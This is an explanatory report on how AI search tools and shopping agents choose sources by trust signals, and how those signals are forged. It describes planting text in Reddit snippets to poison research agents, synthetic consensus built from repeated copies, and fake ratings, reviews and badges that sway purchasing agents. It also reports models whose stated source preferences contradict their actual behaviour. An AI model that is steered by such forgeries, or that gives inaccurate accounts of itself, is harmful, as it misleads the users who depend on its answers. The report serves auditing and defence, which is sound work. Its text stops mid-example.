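# Manipulation of the trust and reputation signals that AI systems use to select sources

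## What it means for an AI system to trust a source

An AI search tool searches the web and writes an answer to the user's question. Examples include ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results). A classic search engine returns a list of pages for the reader to choose from, whereas an AI search tool makes most of that choice itself. It fetches a few dozen pages, draws on a handful and links to those as its sources. A deep-research agent runs many searches on one question and writes a report with citations.

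AI systems rely on trust signals to choose sources. A trust signal is anything a system treats as a sign that a source is reliable, such as its type, standing, popularity or agreement with other sources. A system trusts a source to the extent that these signals lead it to retrieve, cite or repeat that source. "Trust" here describes the system's behavior and does not imply that it has an attitude toward the source.

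An industry now shapes web content so that AI systems will cite or repeat it. Its practitioners call this work generative engine optimization (GEO) or answer engine optimization (AEO). Much of it is ordinary editing, but some of it is forgery, using fake accounts, votes and text that now cost very little. Anyone who runs, buys or audits an AI search system therefore has to judge how far to rely on its choice of sources. That judgment depends on which signals the system responds to, how much they cost to forge, and which defenses work.

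### From question to cited answer

When someone asks an AI search tool for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin, the tool will probably rewrite the question into search queries rather than search for those exact words. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after looking at the results, send a narrower query. Google uses the term "query fan-out" for its version in a guide for website owners, where a question about a weedy lawn turns into several searches at once, including one for herbicides and another for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

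Models differ in how much they search. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the stream of events behind ChatGPT's web answers. GPT-5.5 in its quick "Instant" setting issued an average of 1.45 queries per answer and never searched for the user's exact words. GPT-5.4 in its slower "Thinking" setting issued about 12 queries over three rounds, though they observed it on a smaller set of questions.

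Retrieval is the step in which an AI system fetches pages or passages before it writes an answer. A search engine runs the system's queries and ranks the pages it finds. Often the model gets only a snippet, the short summary that the search engine returns with each result. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that a typical snippet is about 25 words long. Reddit blocks simple page downloads, so the three open-source agents in the study normally received only the snippets of Reddit threads. An agent that fetches whole pages may still discard most of the text. Co-STORM, one of the three, keeps a total of 1,000 words from all its sources for each turn of its research.

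The model then writes the answer and adds citations, leaving most of the retrieved pages uncited. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet to a small ChatGPT model through OpenAI's developer interface. The model consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited 3. All 22,315 web addresses it cited came from its own searches, so it never cited a page that those searches had missed. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its ranked list and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20.

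### Where trust enters

The earliest judgments of a text are made on the site that hosts it, often years before any AI system fetches it. A substantial share of what these systems read is user-generated content (UGC), text that ordinary users can add to a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues found that UGC made up 17 to 23% of the pages that the three open-source agents retrieved. Reddit's readers vote comments up or down and its volunteer moderators delete spam, while Wikipedia's editors undo bad changes. Votes can affect what a model reads even if it never receives the vote count, because they help decide which comments appear near the top of a thread, and text near the top is more likely to land in the snippet or to survive when an agent truncates a long page.

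The search engine then ranks the pages. Google says its systems often cannot tell from the words alone whether a page is wrong or exaggerated, so they use signals such as how many good pages link to it. The AI tool receives the ranked results as a list, which may differ from the one Google shows the public. Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries. OpenAI discloses only that its ranking uses "multiple factors".

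The web address and title usually show a source's name and type, so a model has the information to tell a government site from a forum. It is less clear how much models use this information. Tingwei Zhang, one of the Cornell researchers behind the poisoning study, told 404 Media for *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that models treat a random Reddit comment and a government article almost the same. Chen and Koudas found that, at equal rank, websites that the model names without searching had 1.6 times the odds of being cited. Both can be true, because the websites a model is familiar with aren't necessarily reliable.

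Wording matters too. Harold Triedman, Zhang's co-author, told 404 Media that many of these systems use a text's similarity to the query as a stand-in for its accuracy. The home-internet study is consistent with this, at least for which pages get cited. Among pages of the same website, those whose title and paragraphs matched people's questions received more citations. Similarity is a sensible test of relevance but a nearly worthless test of truth, because anyone can phrase a false sentence to fit a question.

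The last signal is agreement between results. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes AI Overviews as built to show only information supported by high-quality web results. It also warns that when the great majority of pages take one view, answers in AI Mode, Google's more conversational search, may reflect the imbalance. Agreement is good evidence when the sources are independent, but a model that receives eight pages of text has no direct way to check whether eight people wrote them. Synthetic consensus occurs when sources that look independent agree because one party made them all.

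### Judgments the model inherits

Triedman says that language models "export their trust" to the moderators and editors of other sites. The models receive little information about that moderation and editing. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, lists the contents of a search result as the address, the title, the date of the last update and the content in encrypted form. It lists no field for votes, the age of the author's account or anything a moderator removed. Such details can reach the model if they appear in the page text. Otherwise, a thread that moderators checked and kept looks the same to the model as one that nobody checked.

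Two kinds of trust signal matter throughout this report. Engagement signals are users' actions, such as votes, likes, comments, follows and downloads. Reputation signals sum up a source's past or standing. They include account age, star ratings, a site's name, and karma, the running score that Reddit derives from the votes on an account's posts. The obvious way to inflate engagement is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many to gain influence in a system that counts identities. Reputation can be faked with an aged account, which someone has built up or bought so that its posting history makes it look like an established user's.

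A language model can reasonably rely on other people's judgments, since it cannot eat at every restaurant in Austin and the regulars of a local food forum know a lot. But moderators judge whether a comment is acceptable in a conversation, which is a lower bar than whether an answer engine should repeat it to strangers as advice. Zhang pointed out that real users recommend good restaurants all the time, so a moderator can hardly forbid such a comment because it might mislead an AI system.

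### Exposure, citation, mention and endorsement

People in this field loosely use "getting into" an AI answer to mean at least four separate outcomes. Zhang and colleagues' test with the Austin question shows all of them. The researchers altered the search results before they reached Co-STORM, without changing the live web. They added one sentence to the snippet of a thread in Reddit's Austin food forum, telling readers to choose Sol Azteca, a restaurant that does not exist.

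- Exposure: planted text reaches the model. The search returned the thread, and the sentence about Sol Azteca came with it.
- Citation: the answer cites the page that carries the planted text. The agent's report listed the Reddit thread as its second source.
- Mention: the answer names the target. Sol Azteca appeared in the report alongside real restaurants.
- Endorsement: the answer recommends the target. The report called Sol Azteca "highly recommended" for people who want authentic Mexican food.

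An AI system can cite a source without mentioning the product it promotes. When Zhang and colleagues planted text on a single page per topic, the page reached Co-STORM in 60.6% of runs. The agent cited the page in all of those runs but named the planted product or business in only about half of them, or 30.7% of all runs. A tester counting citations would therefore have reported about twice as much damage as one counting mentions. Endorsement is a stricter test than mention, and it is the basis of the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the system recommends what the attacker wanted.

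Mentions also occur without citations. In Chen and Koudas's data, when ChatGPT named a brand that the question had not, 46% of the time none of the cited pages contained that brand, and the model had supplied it from memory. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) points out that a citation may also fail to support the sentence it is attached to. Auditors who check only the list of sources will miss both problems.

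### Why a signal has to cost something

A signal is informative only if reliable sources show it more often than unreliable ones do. In terms of odds:

odds that a source is reliable, given the signal = odds beforehand × (share of reliable sources with the signal ÷ share of unreliable sources with it)

In a hypothetical example, 80% of good restaurants and 10% of bad ones have a warm comment on Reddit, so a warm comment multiplies the odds that a restaurant is good by eight. If owners plant comments until 80% of bad restaurants have one too, the multiplier falls to one and a warm comment carries no information about quality, even though the honest comments have not changed. If the share of bad restaurants with a warm comment rises above 80%, the multiplier drops below one and a warm comment becomes evidence that a restaurant is bad.

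The gap between the two shares depends on how much money and effort good and bad sources must spend to get the signal, which is why economists and biologists speak of costly signals. Suppose a good source must spend E to earn the signal, a bad source must spend F to fake it, and being chosen brings a benefit B. A source acquires the signal when B exceeds what it must spend, so the signal separates good sources from bad when E < B < F. If F is no greater than E, no value of B satisfies this condition. Even when F is greater, the signal stops separating them once B rises above F, because faking is then worthwhile for bad sources too.

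Account age is one example of a trust signal. An ordinary user builds up ten years of posts with almost no extra effort, while a forger would have to wait ten years. Where aged accounts are for sale, a forger can buy one instead of waiting, and account age is then useful only to the extent that the price deters forgers.

AI search plausibly lowers F and raises B. F falls because of generated text and cheap accounts, and B rises because one page can feed many answers. For example, the agent OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 product-comparison questions in one of Zhang and colleagues' groups. But in its guide, which PPC Land dates to May 2026, Google tells website owners that chasing inauthentic mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem", because its ranking favors quality and other systems block spam. Google is in effect claiming that F is higher than the sellers of such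 services suggest, but it gives no figures to support this.

### Glue on pizza

The chain can also fail without a forger. In May 2024, shortly after Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, someone searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza". The answer suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. In *The Reason That Google’s AI Suggests Using Glue on Pizza*, Landymore traced the advice to an 11-year-old Reddit comment that was almost certainly a joke.

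The comment had eight upvotes. The host platform's voters had put a sensible answer, that there was too much sauce, at the top of the thread, but the AI answer used the joke anyway. The thread probably surfaced because its title, "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily", is very close to the query. The joke was also phrased as an answer and even named a preferred brand of glue.

Landymore blamed the practice of training models on whatever the internet contains, and pointed to a $60 million deal that gave Google access to Reddit posts for training. Google responded in a blog post, *AI Overviews*, that the feature does not simply generate text from training data, but shows only what top web results back up. This suggests a different fault, and it fits the details better, because the answer closely followed one retrievable comment. Apparently, a single forum comment was enough to count as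 backing.

The same post describes an overview that answered how many rocks a person should eat. Google called this a data void, a topic on which the web has little good material. One of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article, which a geological software company had republished on its website, giving it a more respectable source. The pizza question was not a data void, because the same thread contained a good answer. Google responded by improving its detection of nonsensical queries and limiting the use of satire and of user-generated content that could offer misleading advice.

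9to5Google later reported that AI Overviews was still recommending glue on pizza, now drawing on news articles about the original mistake, though Fortune (2024) reporters who tried similar searches got no AI answer. By then, a system that counted pages connecting glue with pizza would have found far more than before the error, many from established news outlets, even though they all traced back to one joke.

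## Which signals change what AI search relies on

The glue comment was on a well-known site, in a thread with a fitting title, and had a few upvotes. To find out which of these signals a system responds to, an auditor can ask the model, run an experiment or count citations.

Asking a model which sources it prefers takes seconds, but its stated preferences often differ from its behavior. An experiment can isolate the effect of one signal, such as a source's name, by changing it and keeping the text the same, but most such experiments use small, artificial tasks. Citation counts come from real products, where many things vary at once. If a famous site is cited more often, the cause may be its name, its writing or its place in the search results.

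In experiments, models favor official sources, but citation counts from live tools show a much weaker preference for them, partly because a model can only choose from the sources its search returns.

### Governments, newspapers and strangers

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how models react to different types of source. They gave 13 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) two tables that described the same fictional person, building, product or other entity and differed in only one fact. In one example, one table put Sarah Kim's date of birth in October 1986 and the other in August 1987, and the model had to pick a date. The researchers built 7,440 such pairs from 373 entities. Because the entities were fictional, no model could know the right answer from its training. When no source was named, the models chose the altered facts about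 as often as the original ones, so neither version was more believable in itself.

The researchers also invented the sources, which included government agencies such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, newspapers with names built on common American patterns, private individuals, and social media users with handles such as @GrantedMortal7505. Using invented newspapers shows how a model treats newspapers in general, without the influence of a real newspaper's politics and fame.

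Their measure, the source preference metric, is the shift in a model's answer once it sees who provided each table:

source preference = probability of answer A with sources named − probability of answer A without sources

In an example with made-up numbers, a model that sees no sources gives a probability of 0.54 to answer A and 0.36 to answer B, and the remaining 0.10 goes to words that are neither. Dividing both by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. The model may favor A only because its table comes first. When the researchers credit table A to the registry and table B to a social media user, the probability of A rises to 0.75. The source preference is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, or 15 points in favor of the government. The researchers then show the tables in the opposite order. If the probability of the registry's answer now rises from 0.42 to 0.55, the preference is 13 points,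 and the average for the pair is 14. The final score is the average over all pairs. It measures a shift in probability, which may not change the model's answer. A rise from 0.20 to 0.35 also scores 15 points, but the model would still choose the other answer.

All 13 models favored a table with a named source over one marked as having no source. Eleven ranked both governments and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. The ranking that best represents all 13 puts governments first and newspapers second, ahead of the other two. This overall order held when the researchers reworded the instructions and when they let the models decline to answer.

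All the models also tended to side with the more popular source. The researchers gave newspapers a low or high circulation (100 to 5,000 or 25,000 to 600,000) and fictional social media users a low or high follower count (1 to 99 or 1,000 to 999,999), and these figures were enough to shift the models' factual answers. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabeled the circulation figure as an article ID, which suggests the models weren't just reacting to large numbers. Age, gender and academic titles had only weak effects.

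These results seem to contradict Tingwei Zhang's remark that models treat a random Reddit comment and a government article almost the same, but the two tests differed. Schuster and colleagues showed their models two contradictory claims, each with a label, under instructions that mentioned sources. When they removed the mention of sources, the advantage of a named source over an unnamed one shrank, and for individuals it varied from model to model. In the restaurant test, no official page contradicted the sentence about Sol Azteca. A preference for official sources helps a model choose between conflicting claims, but many commercial questions don't produce such a conflict.

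### Majority or repetition

Earlier research found that models tend to follow the majority. But an answer with more supporters usually also takes up more of the text, so a model might be responding to the number of supporters or to the amount of text. To separate these effects, Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users, the most and least preferred types of source, and gave the social media side extra support in three ways. The last column below shows the average change in source preference, compared with one agency against one user.

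| Support on the social media side | Users | Copies of the table | Change in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| Two users, credited together on one copy | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

When two users shared a single copy of the table, the models kept the government's answer. When the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the social media answer, even if both copies carried the same username. Adding a second user made a difference of only about 4 points with two copies and about 6 with one. Nearly all of the apparent preference for the majority was therefore a response to repeated text.

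When the model reads its sources, someone creating synthetic consensus apparently gains a lot by adding a second copy but little by using a second identity. Identities may still matter earlier, when a platform counts votes or a search engine selects which pages to return.

The 30-point figure may not apply to commercial products. The experiment tested only identical copies, whereas real forgers reword. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and they come from families such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 that are now well behind the leading systems. A stronger model might notice that one user had posted the same table twice. The weakness can also be reduced, since the researchers trained one small model to resist most of it.

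### Familiar names

A model may know the names of real sources from its training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six developers on pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but were attributed to different outlets. The model had to pick the story with the higher journalistic standards. Similar tests used research papers attributed to different journals and products attributed to different online shops. A model that judged only the content would choose each name about half the time. The larger models deviated most from this, and models with strong preferences largely preferred the same names.

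Some of this reliance on reputation is sensible, because the models favored a source mainly in its own field, much as a careful person would. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but 19% of the time for papers on computer vision, and Best Buy in 97% of comparisons for electronics but only 51% for groceries.

In a more realistic test, the researchers took 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. For each event, the model chose one of three articles. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed the choices, and the model chose right-leaning articles more often when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the model not to favor any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the bias.

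The models were less reliable when a familiar source appeared under another form of its name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons that used the organization's full name, but in 53% of those that used its X handle. The researchers warn that the same weakness could let an impostor benefit from a trusted source's reputation by using a similar name.

They also replaced names with credentials. All the models preferred journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. But some models preferred sources with more followers, while others preferred those with fewer. The effect of a news outlet's age depended on whether the prompt gave the number of years or the founding date.

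The finding on followers is in tension with Schuster and colleagues' results, where every model favored the larger follower count. The difference may come from the tasks. Schuster and colleagues contrasted tiny accounts with much larger ones and asked for a fact, whereas Khan and colleagues asked about journalistic quality, which popularity may not indicate. Either way, an auditor can't assume that a follower count has the same effect in every system.

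An auditor also can't rely on asking a model which signals it favors, because its answer may not match its behavior. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-Mini directly, it seemed to favor sources with fewer followers, but it gave more weight to high follower counts when it chose between articles. Schuster and colleagues ran 195 comparisons between stated and actual preferences. The stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behavior but stronger in 139 of them, and in the opposite direction in 38.

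When a model doesn't know the names, it has to use other cues. Khan and colleagues had models choose between mostly obscure Amazon sellers of the same product. Some models put more weight on price and others on ratings. Prompts easily changed these preferences. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time by default and 70% when told to prioritize price. Telling a model what to look for evidently works better than telling it to ignore a name.

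A brand's name can affect a model's product rankings more than a publisher's name. Chen and Koudas gave the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini sets of five products, with a factual profile of each and a third-party excerpt about it, and then hid or revealed the brands' and publishers' names. Revealing the brands changed the top three 2.1 times as much as repeating the same prompt did in ChatGPT's model, and 3.3 times as much in Gemini's. Revealing the publishers changed it 1.3 and 1.6 times as much, respectively. Even when the researchers stated in the prompt that the brand names were random, ChatGPT's model put the same profile in its top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another.

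Web search doesn't seem to correct the tools' bias toward market-leading brands. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found the same bias with search on and off, partly because models often include popular brands in their search queries. Rewriting product pages without changing the facts did not significantly improve ranking, which is bad for unknown companies with honest products. Because of this bias, forged support for a famous brand adds to an advantage the brand already has, so a tester should try unknown names as well as known ones.

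### What the live tools cite

In field data, AI tools often draw more on third-party coverage than on companies' own pages. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen and Chen, 2025), from the same University of Toronto group as the home-internet research, compared Google with GPT-4o with web search on requests for rankings, such as the ten best smartphones. In the US results for consumer electronics, independent media and review sites made up 92.1% of GPT-4o's sources, and social platforms made up almost none. Google drew 32.9% of its results from brands' sites and 15.4% from social platforms, which leaves about half for independent sites. For cars, the independent share was 81.9% in GPT-4o and 45.1% in Google.

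Other data show a similar pattern, though the categories don't match exactly. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), companies' official sites received 12.9% of citations, while news media, industry portals, and social media and independent creators together received about 69%. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* reports that official, news and specialist sites received 79 to 88% of citations, depending on the platform, but Reddit was still the third most frequent domain.

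The type of question can reverse the preference. In Chen and Koudas's data on home internet, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the providers' own websites. For the same questions, 83% of Gemini's citations went to third parties, including 13% to Reddit. A provider's own page is a reasonable source for what it charges but a poor one for whether its service is any good.

Official sites do worse in live tools than the experiments suggest. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Liu and colleagues ran 11,500 queries through ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini in December 2025. Both AI tools were less likely than ordinary search to use government, education and popular sites. The top source came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini.

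This doesn't refute Schuster and colleagues, because a model that would give more weight to the Civil Registry can't do so if its search never returns the registry's page. Access also affects which sources get cited. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including Reuters and the BBC, and Grossman and colleagues found that all 21 opt out of such use through Google's crawler setting.

A site's name also doesn't guarantee that a person wrote the page. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) classified 61 of 520 cited Reddit pages, about 12%, as highly likely to be AI-generated. The exact share is uncertain because such methods mislabel some human text as AI-generated and some AI-generated text as human.

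### How much goes to Reddit

Reddit dominates the user-generated content that AI systems retrieve. In Zhang and colleagues' study of three research agents, it supplied 54 to 71% of the user-generated pages. Most figures for the commercial tools come from marketing firms, which sell advice or software for gaining visibility in AI answers and so benefit when the subject looks important. The firms also count different things.

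*We Analyzed 248K Reddit Posts* (Loktionova, 2025), a study by the marketing-software firm Semrush, counted the answers that contained a Reddit link. The marketing platform Profound measured Reddit's share of over a billion citations, according to Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore*. Ahrefs, another marketing-software firm, found that ChatGPT cites about half of the pages it retrieves, as reported in *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)* (Linehan, 2026). Easygoing Nerd's *Why ChatGPT Cites Your Page (or Doesn't)* relays Ahrefs' figure for Reddit. The agency DEJAN made a similar count, according to 97th Floor's *Elevator Talk* (2026).

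| Data from | What the percentage counts | ChatGPT / OpenAI | Perplexity | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semrush (Loktionova), October 2025 | Answers that contain a Reddit link | 12.6% | 3.5% | 9% (AI Mode) |
| Profound (Axios), September to October 2025 | Citations that go to Reddit | 1.2% | 6.3% | 2.3% (AI Overviews) |
| Ahrefs (Easygoing Nerd), 2026 | Retrieved Reddit pages that the tool cites | 1.93% | – | – |
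| DEJAN (97th Floor), 2026 | Retrieved Reddit pages that the tool cites | 0.61% | – | 9 to 60% |

Semrush's and Profound's figures for ChatGPT can both be right. If a typical answer has ten links and one answer in eight includes a single Reddit link, Reddit gets about 1.2% of all links. The Perplexity figures are harder to reconcile. If answers have similar numbers of links, a site's share of links can't exceed the share of answers that link to it, yet the reported share of links is 6.3% and the reported share of answers is only 3.5%. The two firms must have used quite different questions or counted differently.

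In Ahrefs' data, ChatGPT cited 88% of the pages from its general web search but fewer than 2% of those from Reddit, which made up two-thirds of all the pages it retrieved but didn't cite. Chen and Koudas also found that, among pages at equal rank, Reddit threads had 0.30 times the odds of being cited. Search Engine Journal concluded that Reddit can shape answers without receiving credit. That is plausible, but these counts can't establish it, because a model may also read a thread and ignore it. Testing it would require removing the threads and checking whether the answer changes.

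All these shares go out of date quickly. Semrush recorded a steep drop in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit and Wikipedia in autumn 2025, followed by a partial recovery. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) covered another sudden fall in August 2026, whose cause is unconfirmed. Chen and Koudas measured how long differences in citations between pages of the same website last. For ChatGPT, consecutive two-week periods shared 40% of this variation, but periods ten weeks apart shared only 14%. Buyers shown a vendor's chart of top sources should ask when the vendor collected the data.

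### Relevance and position

*What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) compares the effect of trust cues with that of other features of a page. The researchers, who work for the software company Sprinklr, ran 252,000 trials on six models. In each trial, they gave a model two product reviews that differed in only one of 18 factors and recorded which review its answer cited first. They used invented brand names so that a brand's fame couldn't affect the results.

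In all six models, it mattered whether the review was about the right product, gave a price, had a recent date, and came first in the list. Confident wording and evidence for claims also helped, but less consistently. Higher ratings or more reviews ("social proof") had a statistically significant effect in only two or three models. Still, the estimates favored the better-rated product in all six, so the result is better read as weak evidence for an effect than as evidence against one.

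Position also mattered in Chen and Koudas's field data. A page's rank in ChatGPT's own list explained 26.8% of the choice between retrieved pages, by a standard statistical measure of fit. Adding the page's match to the question and all its other measured features raised this only to 32.5%. Part of the effect comes from the order in which the model reads the pages. When the researchers gave ChatGPT's model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a source in 60% of answers when the source came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such difference.

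But a page's reputation may help determine its rank, so rank and trust aren't really separate explanations. Chen and Koudas found that matching text explained little of the order of ChatGPT's list, so the order must depend on signals they couldn't observe.

Among pages on the same website, those with links from more other websites received more citations, especially from Gemini. In ChatGPT, links were associated with which pages its search retrieved but not with which of those pages it cited. A test that gave the model a fixed set of pages would therefore have missed the association.

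### Whether votes matter

Votes could work the same way, but the figures that marketers quote most often suggest that votes don't matter. In Semrush's study, the Reddit posts that AI tools cited had a median of 5 to 8 upvotes, depending on the tool, and 11 to 19 comments. About 80% had fewer than 20 upvotes. Loktionova concluded that engagement doesn't determine visibility. Limy, another marketing firm, found a median of 11 upvotes among 200 cited posts. Profound's *The Data on Reddit and AI Search* goes further, stating that AI "does not index for upvotes or karma".

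The data can't support a conclusion that strong, because they describe only the posts that the tools cited. Semrush's figures imply that about 20% of cited posts had at least 20 upvotes. If only 5% of all posts on the same subjects had that many, those posts would be almost five times as likely to be cited as the rest. If 20% did, upvotes would make no difference. Semrush doesn't give this percentage, so its data fit both cases. They do show that AI tools cite unpopular posts, so a filter that accepted only highly rated threads would discard most of what these tools now use.

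Votes on the post may also be the wrong measure, since the answer to a question is often in the comments, which have their own votes. Among the most-cited outside threads that the marketing firm OtterlyAI tracked in 2026, posts had a median of 8 upvotes and comments had a median of 22.5.

OtterlyAI also posted on the same topics for 60 days in two Reddit communities, one active and one dormant, as an experiment. AI tools cited the active community 426 times and the dormant one 48 times. The firm attributes the gap to comments rather than votes, but acknowledges that its design can't separate the two.

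Another problem with the comparison is that the active community had 1,485 subscribers and the dormant one had 7. OtterlyAI describes the posts as identical, but its table gives a median length of 19.5 words in the active community and 670 in the dormant one. The active community also ranked better on Google, at an average position of about 50 against 72, so search ranking may have made the difference. Comments signal popularity, but unlike upvotes they also add text. A typical active thread contained 890 words of discussion, which gave a search engine far more text to match with a query.

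In contrast, the marketing agency Seer Interactive's *What AI Thinks About Your Brand Is Already Written* reports a correlation of 0.59 between the volume of social signals and visibility in AI answers, on a scale where 1 means the rankings match perfectly. Fame would produce that correlation even if AI systems didn't use votes or likes, because well-known names attract both social media activity and mentions by language models.

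On this evidence, votes probably have little direct effect on the model in ordinary AI search, because the text it receives often omits the count. The effect could be larger where the count is included, since the models in Schuster and colleagues' study responded readily to follower numbers. Votes more plausibly have an indirect effect, through the order of comments and the search engine's ranking, but none of these studies measured it. This indirect effect may be negligible for narrow questions, where only one or two threads match the query and a search would return them whatever their score.

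An auditor could use a saved copy of a thread to test whether the model responds to vote counts, by changing only the displayed counts, and whether it responds to the position of comments, by changing only their order. The search engine's role is harder to isolate. The auditor would have to compare threads that the search returned with threads of similar wording and age that it did not return, and check whether the returned ones had more votes.

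## Ratings, stars and download counts shown directly to agents

Ordinary AI search often doesn't show the model vote counts, but shops, software registries and social feeds do. A shopping agent sees a star rating and a number of reviews beside every product, and an agent looking for software on GitHub, the main site for open-source projects, sees how many users have "starred" each one. Some agents also install add-ons called skills from registries that display download counts. A skill is a package of instructions and code for a task such as managing a calendar. Because the model reads these ratings and counts directly, forged ones can influence it without first changing a search ranking.

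A rating or count can also influence the choice more here than it would in web search. Two web pages on the same subject differ in wording, detail, date and relevance, so a model has many ways to choose between them. Eight staplers in a shop have nearly the same title, picture and price, so an agent can only choose by the few things that differ, which usually include the rating or count. Numbers are also easier to compare than written praise, since 4.6 stars is clearly higher than 4.5.

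### What a tenth of a star is worth

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects in a mock shop. Each page showed eight Amazon listings in two rows of four, in categories from toothpaste to washing machines. For each of eight categories, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page by shuffling the positions, randomly changing the prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly adding badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". An agent received a screenshot and an instruction to use its best judgment and buy something that would suit a typical person. Because the ratings were randomized, differences in product quality couldn't explain why higher-rated products sold more.

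The researchers then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product gets a score and higher scores make a purchase more likely. For Claude Sonnet 4 the result was:

score = 4.913 × rating + 0.415 × ln(number of reviews) − 1.623 × ln(price) + terms for position, badges and the product itself

chance of purchase = e^score ÷ sum of e^score for all eight products

An extra 0.1 stars adds 0.49 to the score, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^0.49, or about 1.63. A product with a 10% chance of being bought has odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying those by 1.63 raises the chance to 15.4%. The table shows how several changes affect a product that starts at 10%. The row on reviews follows from the fitted coefficients, and the other rows are the researchers' own figures.

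| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Doubling the reviews would also let a seller charge 17 to 37% more, depending on the model, without losing sales. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the review count, going from 50 reviews to 100 helps as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000. If that is right, each fake review helps a new product far more than an established one. But the researchers chose the logarithm when they set up the formula, so their results don't test this directly.

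Some agents don't reliably choose the higher-rated product when the ratings are close. In a separate test, the listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. GPT-4o did not choose it in 71.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always did. The agents made fewer mistakes when the ratings were further apart.

The mock shop left out much of what a deployed agent can do. It had no product pages or review texts, so an agent couldn't read the reviews and notice that they all sounded alike. The figures also date quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, purchases shifted substantially between products, and the model went from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top row. Position and badges still mattered when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, so the bias isn't just an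 effect of reading screenshots. Telling the agents to prioritize price reduced the effect of the "Overall Pick" badge, so a buyer who states clear preferences gets some protection.

### The seller's word and the shop's counter

A business can also claim to be popular. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims in a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built, where AI agents shop for customers and other agents represent restaurants and building contractors. The customer's agent searches, sends messages, receives offers and pays. The researchers gave some businesses descriptions with invented honors, such as a listing in the Michelin guide, or invented popularity, such as "50,000+ satisfied customers", and counted the payments those businesses received.

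Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to both tactics, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted them well. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid the same businesses more often when their descriptions were boastful than when they were honest.

GPT-4.1 therefore resisted invented popularity in this market, yet it was the model most sensitive to ratings and review counts in the mock shop. One possible reason is that a boast in a seller's own description looks like advertising, while a review count appears to come from the shop. The badges in the mock shop fit this explanation, since all three models favored the shop's endorsement and penalized paid placement, although the researchers had assigned both at random. Another possible reason is that Bansal and colleagues told their agents to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price, and popularity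 has no bearing on that.

The two explanations call for different precautions. If the apparent source of the claim matters most, a forged counter will mislead even models that ignore boasts in a description. Precise instructions will help against both boasts and forged counters if the task matters most. A buyer could test which explanation is right by putting the same false number first in the description and then in the counter, while keeping the instructions the same.

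Some of the resistance may also come from haste. Across all the models, agents accepted the first offer 60 to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage in most cases. In some tests Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. A fake award is less likely to influence an agent that doesn't compare offers, but that agent isn't exercising good judgment either. The market was also static, so businesses didn't build up a record and agents didn't learn from bad purchases.

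### How a small early forgery can grow

In both experiments the numbers stayed fixed while the agents chose, but on a live platform each choice changes the count the next agent sees. In a hypothetical registry, ten equally good add-ons have 10 downloads each, and someone fakes 30 more for one of them.

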